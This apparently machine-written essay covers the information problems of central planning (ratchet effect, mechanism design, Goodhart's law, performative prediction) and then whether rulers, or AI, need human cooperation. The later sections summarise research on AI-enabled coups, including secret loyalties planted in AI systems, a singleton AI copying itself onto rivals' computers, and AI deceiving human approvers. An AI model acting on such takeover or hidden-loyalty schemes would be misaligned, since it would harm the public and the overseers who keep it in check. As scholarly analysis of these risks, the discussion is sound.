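Soviet planners wanted every factory to produce as much as it could, but only the factory's manager knew how much that was. The planners estimated it from past results, a practice known as "planning from the achieved level". They took last year's output, added something for higher productivity, and made the total this year's target. Managers who met the target received a bonus worth 40 to 60% of their monthly salary, and a larger one if they exceeded it, according to Linz's *Ratchet Effect*. But a good year raised the next target without bringing the factory more materials, so managers had a reason to hold output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

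Suppose a tractor factory has a target of 100. It can make 110 tractors in a normal year, but only 105 when parts arrive late, which happens one year in five. The manager earns 50 roubles for meeting the target and 1 rouble for each extra tractor. If she makes 110 this year, she earns 60 roubles, but next year's target will be 110 and she will have a one-in-five chance of losing the 50 roubles. If she stops at 105, she earns 5 roubles less now but is certain to meet the next target. The risk would cost her at least 10 roubles on average, so she stops at 105.

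Linz reports that managers saved the materials they held back for later targets, traded them unofficially for cash or favours, or used them to make extra goods that they hid from the planners. Managers also asked for more inputs than they needed. They were reluctant to adopt new technology because planners added the expected savings to the next target. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a Moscow party secretary's complaint that managers were clinging to obsolete equipment to fulfil the plan.

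More data of the same kind would not have helped. A planner who received the factory's output every hour would have a more detailed record of 105 tractors, but would still need the number 110, which no production record contains. If the planner analysed the records more cleverly, the manager would have even more reason to keep good results out of them.

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses the Soviet archives to study managers who fell short of their targets and reported goods that did not exist. Customers would notice missing deliveries, so a manager often needed a customer to join the deception and make both firms' books agree. After a secret decree of July 1946, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted for such fraud, and four offenders received death sentences. Even so, in the late 1950s officials in the province of Riazan claimed huge increases in meat deliveries. They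 slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as complete, and counted the same meat repeatedly as it circulated between provinces. The province's party leader shot himself when the fraud came out.

A computer that tracked every carcass could have quickly exposed the fraud at Riazan, because false claims about what happened conflict with physical evidence. A factory's hidden capacity is harder to expose because it concerns what the factory could have produced.

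Economists have disputed how strong the ratchet was. David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* argues that East German planners did adjust targets partly in response to performance, and that Granick's own Soviet sources prove him wrong. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, show that managers hold back only under certain conditions. In the tractor example, a manager who expected to be transferred before the next plan would make all 110 tractors.

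### A promise not to learn

The planner could remove the reason for hiding by promising not to use what it learns. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyses a regulator who deals with the same firm for two periods. A regulator who can make a binding promise offers the same terms twice, and the ratchet effect disappears. But once the firm has shown what it can do, the regulator would like to demand more, and a government usually can't bind its successors.

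Laffont and Tirole prove that without a binding promise, no set of first-period terms will make firms of every ability reveal themselves. A firm that pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is loses a little profit now and gains easier terms later. Halving the pretence halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so a small enough pretence always leaves the firm better off. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, had studied a planner facing firms of just two types. That planner can sometimes get firms to reveal their type, but may have to offer first-year terms that would be too generous if there were no second year.

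In the 1980s, Soviet reformers lengthened the plan period to five years, which was something like a promise not to raise targets sooner. Linz reports that the ratchet survived because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets. Competition seems to work better. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments that found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms had no alternatives, and almost none when either side had to compete. This remedy is unavailable when there is only one employer and it can stop people from leaving.

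Intelligence alone does not solve the planner's problem and may make it worse, because a ruler that infers more from each success gives people more reason to hide their successes. An AI ruler could make more believable promises than a human one if it ran on published code that nobody could alter, but a central authority that controls the code can change it.

### Rules that make honesty pay

An agent's *private information* is what it knows about its own costs, wishes or actions and may have reason to hide. Leonid Hurwicz, once Lange's research assistant in Chicago, made private information part of the theory of economic systems. From 1960 he described an economic system as a set of messages that agents can send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome. The centre chooses the rule, and each agent then chooses the message that serves it best. In 1972 Hurwicz called a rule "incentive-compatible"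 if honesty is each agent's best choice. The search for rules that produce a desired result when agents are self-interested and have private information became *mechanism design*, which is a theory of governing in the sense used here.

An authority can sometimes find rules that make honesty the best choice. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction that a city could use to give a market stall to the trader who values it most. Traders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the stall is worth £80 to one trader. If the best rival bid is £70, she pays £70 whether she bids £71 or £200, so bidding less than £80 can't save her money but might lose her the stall. If the best rival bid is £90, she could win only by paying more than the stall is worth to her. She therefore does best to bid exactly what it is worth to her, whatever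 the others bid, and the city can find the right trader without knowing anything about the market trade.

When many things are auctioned at once, finding the best way to divide them among bidders can take a computer a very long time. Thirty radio licences, for example, can be combined into more than a billion packages. An approximate answer may not be good enough, because the extension of Vickrey's method to many goods relies on finding the exact best allocation. Without it, bidders may gain by lying. A faster computer can therefore help keep bidders honest in these auctions, though it could not help the tractor planner in this way.

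Communities make many decisions without payments, for example by voting, and honesty is then harder to secure. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that uses people's rankings, without chance or money, to choose one of at least three options, provided that people may rank the options in any order and every option can win. Under any such rule, either one particular person always gets her favourite, or someone can sometimes do better by lying about her ranking.

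Suppose 100 residents vote on a transport project. A tram gets 40 votes, a bus lane 35 and a cycle path 25, so the tram wins. If the cycle path's supporters prefer the bus lane to the tram, they can get the bus lane by pretending it is their first choice. Another voting rule might remove this opportunity, but it would create others.

No ruler, however intelligent, can devise an exception, because the theorem covers every rule that meets its conditions. Some choices fall outside those conditions. If a town is choosing a speed limit and each resident wants it as close as possible to her own ideal, the town can ask for everyone's ideal and take the median. A resident who wants 30 when the median is 40 gains nothing by saying 10, because the median stays at 40. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that lying sometimes helps the liar, not that it does so often or causes much harm. Voters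 rarely know enough about one another to lie well, and computer scientists have shown that under some voting rules a successful lie can be hard to compute. Good AI assistants would help voters overcome some of these obstacles, so more intelligence among the governed could make voting less honest.

### Why some good trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any rule could ensure that every worthwhile sale between one buyer and one seller takes place. Each knows what the object is worth to them but, in the main example, knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile if the buyer's value, b, is higher than the seller's, s, and the gain is b − s. If every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, because the buyer values the object more in half of all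 pairs, and in those pairs the values differ by 1/3 on average.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each name a price in secret and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade halfway between the two. Each has a reason to misstate what the object is worth to them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller who values the object at s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer who values it at b offers ⅔b + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total. They trade only if b exceeds s by at least ¼.

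To find the expected gain, let d stand for the difference b − s. Positive differences occur with density 1 − d, so small ones are the most common, and the two expected gains are:

All worthwhile trades: ∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

Only trades with d ≥ ¼: ∫ from ¼ to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64 ≈ 0.141

The traders therefore achieve about 84% of the possible gain. They miss seven in every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the ones that offer the smallest gains.

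Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other scheme does better if both sides can refuse to take part and nobody else puts in money. Their proof covers every possible scheme because it uses the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure and the strategies people use in it, an intermediary could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the intermediary could have gained by acting differently in the original procedure. The limit for procedures in which people are honest is therefore the limit for all procedures, including those nobody has invented.

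Full efficiency isn't possible without a subsidy, because the buyer and seller have to be paid to be honest. As in Vickrey's auction, the buyer will be honest if her own report can't change her price, for example if she pays the seller's value. The seller will be honest if he receives the buyer's value. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so someone else has to supply the remaining 0.2. This shortfall equals the gain from the trade, which averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

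Their general theorem requires the seller's and buyer's ranges of values to overlap, and every value in each range to be possible. If the seller's value were certainly below 0.5 and the buyer's certainly above it, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5. The loss also tends to shrink in markets with many buyers and sellers, but many important deals have few parties. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) starts from the theorem to study negotiations over several assets at once, such as patent portfolios.

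### Power in place of knowledge

A ruler who can compel people to take part can secure every worthwhile sale without outside money. The ruler can run the subsidised scheme and charge every buyer and every seller 1/12, whether or not they trade. This raises 1/6 per pair, which covers the average subsidy. It is still in everyone's interest to report honestly, because the charge does not depend on what anyone reports.

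After the charge, however, some people expect to lose. A buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 from the subsidised scheme, which is less than the charge if b is below about 0.41. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect to lose. About two in five people on each side would therefore stay away if they could. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown in 1979 that efficient schemes without subsidies exist if some participants can expect to lose.

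A ruler who can use compulsion must still learn from the traders what the object is worth to them, but can charge those who gain little to fund the incentives for those who gain a lot to report honestly. This raises the expected gain per pair from 9/64 to 1/6, or by about 0.026. An outside subsidy has the same effect on trade but is funded by taxpayers, who may not want to pay either.

The traders also have to trust the ruler. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out what a profit-seeking broker would do if the two sides could trade only through him. He would allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least ½. The total expected gain would fall to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker would keep half of that. He could take this much even though both traders can refuse to trade, and a ruler who could forbid refusal could take more.

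### Targets that stop working

The theorems about trading and voting assume that people's wishes are fixed and deal with what people will report. Once a policy is in force, people may also change what they do. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The Bank had relied on an apparently stable relation between interest rates and the demand for money. That relation broke down in the early 1970s, although changes in banking regulation also contributed.

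Goodhart's law is now better known in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Soviet industry offers many examples. Weight may have been a fair guide to output before anyone was paid for it, but Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories with targets in tonnes were making the heaviest chandeliers they could.

Part of the law is statistical. If half of the variation in schools' test scores is luck, a school that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. A ministry that copies the school's methods will be disappointed even if nobody cheated. A good statistician can correct for luck. But if teachers respond to the ministry's interest by drilling pupils for the test, the statistician can't use the old data to predict how much scores will rise, because nobody was drilling when the data were collected.

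The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic forecasting in 1976. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation and the government produces 5%, unemployment drops to 3.5%. People then come to expect 5% and ask for higher wages, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays high. A forecaster relying on the earlier data would have expected unemployment to stay at 3.5%. People adjusted to the policy, just as the listeners learned to discount the announcer's exaggerations.

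Lucas recommended modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and working out how people will behave from that. This is difficult, but his critique doesn't imply that it is impossible. A more intelligent ruler might largely escape the problem by predicting how people will adapt, but it would still lack evidence about policies nobody has tried. Local trials would supply some, though people may respond differently to a six-month trial in one town than to a permanent national law.

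### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, which changes the interest rates again.

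Suppose that 4% of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to actual default. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next results are 7.5% and 7.75%, and the sequence settles at 8%, where the prediction is correct. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the results would be 8.8%, 14.6%, 21.5% and so on, rising until the bank ran out of creditworthy borrowers.

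Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition under which repeated retraining settles down:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the population can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, while β and γ describe the measure of error that the model minimises. With a larger β, the error's slope can change faster as the settings or the data change. With a larger γ, the error rises more steeply on either side of its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For the bank, which uses squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. It holds when ε is 0.5 and fails when ε is 1.2.

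If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds that when the threshold is exceeded in a case like the bank's, predictions move away from the stable point even if the modeller adjusts them gradually.

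Predictions that settle down don't necessarily lead to good outcomes, so an authority whose forecasts keep coming true may be governing badly. At 8% the bank's prediction is perfect, but its own interest rates cause half of the defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges on the setting with the largest error when ε is between half the threshold and the threshold.

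A more intelligent authority can overcome much of this. A bank that knew how interest rates affect default could take that into account when setting its rates, instead of adjusting them after each round of results. Retraining faster would only take it through the same sequence sooner. The only lender in a country affects borrowers' finances much more than one small lender does, so ε is likely to be larger for a central authority. The theory assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, but those who remember how the authority treated them last time may not.

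### Watching instead of asking

An AI might learn people's private information from their behaviour without asking for it. The theorem about the buyer and the seller would then matter less. If an AI could tell that both values lay in the same range of width 0.1, and were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the expected loss from failed trades would fall from 0.026 to 0.0026. If it could tell that the seller's value was below 0.5 and the buyer's was above 0.5, the loss would disappear. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that private information exists, but they do not prove that nobody can discover it.

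People who know that an authority is watching their behaviour can change it to mislead the authority, just as they can falsify a report. A shopper who discovers that an app raises the price after she has searched three times will search once, or borrow a friend's phone. The app can learn about her reliably only while she doesn't know how it uses her searches, or while changing her habits would be more trouble than the savings are worth.

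A planner could therefore look for signs that are expensive to fake, such as a factory's machinery and electricity use. It could also base each factory's target on the output of similar factories, so that no manager raises her own target by doing well. This would weaken the ratchet without any promise, and an AI might make the comparisons much fairer by allowing for differences in equipment and supplies. It would fail if managers agreed to hold back together, and Harrison's cases show that Soviet managers could conspire even under threat of prison. (An owner of AI agents may have another option, because it can sometimes inspect their inner workings.)

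The planner's problem is harder when firms' activities have to fit together. Litwack (1993), in *Coordination, Incentives, and the Ratchet Effect*, extends the problem to this case. As firms need more coordination, their information becomes more valuable to the planner, but the cost of getting them to reveal it honestly rises by even more.

How much people hide also depends on what they expect the authority to do. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who knows exactly how efficient a firm is leaves it with just enough to stay in business, so the firm has reason to conceal its efficiency. Drivers report accidents to navigation apps without payment, since the reports help other drivers and take little effort. They might stop if the city used the same reports to decide whom to fine.

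## Do rulers need the cooperation of those they rule, and would an AI?

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded millions of armed men. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the building in Moscow where Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, other commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

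More than four centuries earlier, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie had explained in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how this can happen. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and borrows the rest from the people who serve him. If his subjects all stopped serving him, he would fall without being attacked, like a giant statue that has lost its base.

La Boétie also asked why people go on serving, and answered that they do so partly from habit and partly for profit. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear and look after six hundred others, who in turn look after six thousand. Enough people therefore gain from the tyranny to hold down the rest.

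The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed because they are so many, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He added that a Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like animals against their will, but still had to persuade his guards. A ruler therefore needs willing cooperation mainly from the people who coerce everyone else. If machines could do the guards' work, Hume's argument would be much weaker.

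Guards may obey a ruler they all want gone, because refusing alone is dangerous. Suppose the first of 100 guards will refuse an order whatever the others do, the second will refuse after seeing one refusal, the third after seeing two, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. If the second guard needs to see two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses and the ruler survives. The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

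The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better because they attract more people, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. She attributes the decline, which began before police forces had today's AI, to smaller turnouts and to rulers who have learned how to respond.

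### The supporters a ruler has to pay

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues turned La Boétie's pyramid into a theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the winning coalition is the group of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, and the selectorate is the larger group from which a ruler could recruit them.

A simplified example shows why the two sizes matter. Suppose a ruler has £100 million a year and needs 100 supporters out of 1,000 possible ones. A challenger promises to split the whole £100 million among his own 100 supporters, or £1 million each. But a supporter who deserts the ruler has only a one-in-ten chance of being among them, so the offer is worth £100,000 to her. The ruler can keep her by paying slightly more than that. Keeping all 100 supporters costs him about £10 million, which leaves him £90 million.

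A ruler who pays each supporter £100,000 would spend £1 million if he needed ten supporters and £50 million if he needed 500. With 500 people to please, he might do better to spend the money on roads or clean water, which benefit everyone at once. *The Logic of Political Survival* uses this reasoning to explain why democracies, which need large coalitions, tend to provide more public services than dictatorships.

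Dictators have good reason to worry about the people closest to them. Political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on work by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who attribute autocrats' survival to buying supporters, repressing opponents and cultivating a good public image.

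*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen to this coalition if AI systems that obey a dictator could run the state's key functions. The dictator would no longer need human supporters to administer the country and put down revolts, so the number of supporters he has to pay in the example would fall towards zero.

### What gets lost in a hierarchy

Orders also go wrong when nobody rebels. Gordon Tullock, an American economist and former diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials have to interpret the orders they receive and add their own mistakes and preferences before passing them on. In 1967 Anthony Downs described the same problem in *Inside Bureaucracy*, and Oliver Williamson used it to model how large a firm can grow. Williamson called the share of an order's intent lost on the way down a hierarchy *control loss*.

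Suppose each level of a hierarchy carries out 90% of what the level above intended. With seven levels, an order passes down six times, so about 53% (0.9⁶) of the leader's intent reaches the bottom.

Leaders need so many levels because one person can supervise only a few others. If everyone supervises ten people, seven levels are just enough to direct a million workers. Adding another level multiplies the wage bill by about ten but the useful work by only nine, which Williamson used to explain why firms stop growing. If everyone could supervise 100 people, four levels would be enough and 73% of the intent would survive. If an AI could instruct all million workers directly, 90% would survive, and the other 10% would still be lost because the workers would be no more obedient than before.

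These figures are illustrations, since nobody can measure a percentage of intent. They probably exaggerate the loss, because leaders compensate by sending inspectors, going over the heads of middle managers and setting up rival agencies that report on one another. Downs expected subordinates to respond by putting more effort into evasion. Control loss also does some good. An official who knows that the wells in her district are dry won't carry out an order to irrigate with them, which saves work that a more obedient hierarchy would have wasted.

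Information gets lost on the way up, too. If each official passes on half of what he hears, the leader of a seven-level hierarchy receives 1/64 of it, or less than 2%. The officials choose which half to pass on, and in a dictatorship they have reason to leave out the bad news. The more people fear a dictator, the less he can find out what they think of him, and the less he can trust their praise. Ronald Wintrobe, a Canadian economist, called this the *dictator's dilemma*.

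China's Great Leap Forward shows how much damage this can do. In 1958 Mao Zedong demanded enormous increases in farm output, and local officials competed to report them. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state based its share on the inflated figures, which left many villages with too little to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. The famine killed tens of millions of people.

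*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore starts to choose subordinates for loyalty instead of competence. As a result, he ends up badly informed and more likely to make a disastrous decision, even though he acts rationally throughout.

### Which helpers could AI replace?

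Most governments would have less reason to treat their citizens well if they didn't need them, though nobody has yet seen a modern state in that position. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues build their case on this dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. A government that wants a skilled workforce has reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has reason to extend political rights. People influence a state visibly by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for them may matter more.

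Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can overthrow it if it treats them or their families too badly, and can refuse particular orders, as the KGB unit did in Moscow. An army of obedient machines would do neither. Svolik's figures on coups suggest that dependence on soldiers and police is the ruler's most important dependence. It is also one of the hardest to remove completely, because somebody has to build, repair and supply the machines, and as long as those people are human, they can refuse too.

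Officials would probably be easier to replace, since much of their work consists of reading and writing. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI officials under their owners' control would not take bribes, build their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. They would also shorten the hierarchy, which would reduce control loss. Citizens might at first notice only that permits arrived faster and corruption fell. But they would lose the human clerk or judge who can decide that a rule makes no sense in their case. Laws written by and for machines might also become too complicated for people to use.

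*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, bases the argument about taxpayers on countries that live off natural resources. A government that gets its money from oil gains little by educating its people. If AI did most of the work in an economy, governments could tax AI companies for their money and would have equally little reason to invest in anyone. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for AI revenue to reach similar levels.

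Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth doesn't settle how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion in the south and spent money to prevent another. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

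Researchers also disagree about how often oil harms politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the profits. Either way, the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them if he fears them. AI could remove both the need and the fear, because it might replace soldiers as well as taxpayers.

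The fourth group is informants. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 180,000 informants in a population of 16 million, which together made one for every 60 people. Cameras and software can do some of this work with far fewer people, and there is evidence that they help.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition and protest in China. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. The economists used the weather to test whether it worked, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought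 more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts then developed more new products, so repression and innovation supported each other.

Using the weather helps separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of whatever made the authorities buy them. But the data on unrest come from news reports, which Chinese censors influence, and the study measures protest without showing whether people became more content. The authorities also still need police to make arrests. In November 2022, people in several large cities protested against China's Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the police traced many of the protesters afterwards. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the spread of the virus and the economic cost probably also influenced its decision.

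Surveillance may change how a government treats the people who don't protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems. Surveillance was followed by more spending on public security, more arrests of activists and less spending on public services. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone reasonably happy if it can't identify its opponents, and that surveillance lets it arrest them instead. This is perhaps the best evidence for the fear that governments will do less for people as they need them less, although it concerns local governments and systems much simpler than current AI.

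### Coups, drift and the singleton

A small group might use AI to seize power quickly. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would be hard to detect and might pass to later systems they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover and break into an opponent's computers. In each case the plotters would avoid having to ask other people to act, the problem that defeated the Soviet officials in 1991. The paper recommends that military AI obey the law before any individual, and that outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties.

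Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no plot. Companies that replace staff with cheaper AI outcompete those that don't, and governments adopt AI because rival governments do. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they reduce the need for people. As people earn less, they have less influence over what companies make. Companies that profit from AI also gain influence over laws and public opinion, which they can use to resist efforts to slow the change. In this account, everyone may be prosperous for a long time while losing the ability to change course.

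The argument is weak where it moves from people being unnecessary to people being powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and do rather well in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on working-age people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade while people were still essential to armies and power stations, they would have time to write protections into law.

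The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of the world. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the singleton to use its power well or control every detail.

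Rulers today rarely want to conquer everything. According to Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, this is because conquest takes a lot of resources and the most valuable thing a conqueror could take is often the skill of the conquered, which enslaving them largely destroys. An AI might not face either problem. If it were far stronger than its rivals, it could defeat them using few resources, and it could replace their skills by copying itself onto their computers. Hoffman thinks a singleton (a single agent in control of the world) would almost certainly last once established, because it would have the motive and the means to stop new rivals from appearing.

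### What could stand in the way

Several AI systems of similar strength might prevent any one of them from ruling. If one had 30% of the world's computing power and seven others had 10% each, the strongest could defeat the others one at a time, but not all seven together. Whether it succeeded would depend on how quickly the seven noticed and whether they trusted one another. Hoffman lists other obstacles: secrets leak, leading developers may earn more by renting out their AI than by hoarding it, and a victim can threaten to wreck whatever the attacker wants to capture. But rival AIs would protect people only from rule by a single AI. If the systems didn't need human cooperation, they could share power among themselves and exclude people.

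A second obstacle is that an AI in a data centre needs electricity, chips and buildings, which people currently provide. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, said he expects that a company with a superintelligence would at first have to pay millions of people to build its factories, with the AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. The company would also buy car plants and convert them to make robots. Workers could still go on strike during this period. Kokotajlo thinks it could be short, because he sees nothing in physics to stop an automated economy from doubling every few weeks, as grass does. That rate is an upper bound, though, and he expects the early stages to be much slower.

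*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to show how waiting for test results limits even a very intelligent agent. The agent searches for useful discoveries among many useless ideas. Its intelligence is the chance that it picks the best idea available instead of a random one, but testing an idea takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100.

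Luuk then made ten of the steps wait for authorisation. In the version with fast tests, an agent that chose the best idea 90% of the time was 8.6 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. With the delays, it was 2.8 times as fast. Luuk concludes that institutions should build such delays into important decisions. But the cleverer agent was still much faster, and the simulation doesn't let it deceive or bribe whoever grants the authorisation. Luuk argues that requiring several independent approvals would make deception much harder, but the simulation doesn't test this.

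Such approvals work only if the people who give them understand what they are approving. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intelligence. Voters, courts and auditors can each check a central bank because they can follow what it does. If each independently missed one abuse in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. If none of them could understand an AI's reasoning, they would tend to miss the same abuses, and three checks would catch few more than one would.

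A dictator who replaces his guards with machines may find that the machines don't obey him either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because no police force can threaten an AI agent into confessing or complying. These states would also have to deal with many citizens whom AI had put out of work. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it completely when no people are left to restrain it, and that the AI could keep the power it had seized. This difficulty may not be permanent, since a ruler may be able to inspect and retrain machines in ways he can't with people.

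### Does AI solve the dictator's dilemma?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace, in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to mislead dictators rather than tell them what their officials won't, even though an AI has no family or career to protect. They accept that AI can tell rulers something about what people want without surveys or elections. But the systems learn from data that a repressive society has already distorted, so they can confirm the ruler's mistaken beliefs. Democracies have biased systems too, but the people harmed can protest and somebody may correct the bias, whereas an autocracy's leaders may never find out about it.

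Police records can preserve an error of this kind. Suppose two districts have the same amount of dissent, but officials have always distrusted the first, so it has 60 patrols and the second has 40. The patrols find dissent in proportion to their number, so the records show 60 cases in the first district and 40 in the second. An AI that assigns patrols according to the records will send 60 and 40 again next year, and each year's records will seem to confirm the original prejudice.

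Eddie Yang, a political scientist, has found some support for this argument in his work on what he calls the digital dictator's dilemma. When people censor themselves, their posts contain less information about what they think, so AI systems trained on those posts become worse at identifying opposition. Collecting more such posts doesn't help much, but data from freer countries, where people write more openly, can help.

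A dictator could avoid some of these errors by using measurements that fear doesn't distort. Luis Martínez, an economist, compared countries' official growth figures with satellite images of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and he estimated that they exaggerate annual growth by about 35%. A ruler could use such images to catch his own officials lying. If satellites had been able to estimate crops in 1958, Mao could have used them to learn that the reported harvest was false, though not what peasants thought of the communes. He would also have had to want the truth. The officials who choose an AI's data and test its answers would have the same reasons to please a dictator as those who reported the harvest to Mao.

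### Holding power and getting results

Rulers can do terrible harm without knowing very much. Luuk makes this claim as part of a formula for the impact an agent can have on the world:

impact = IKC + KC + C

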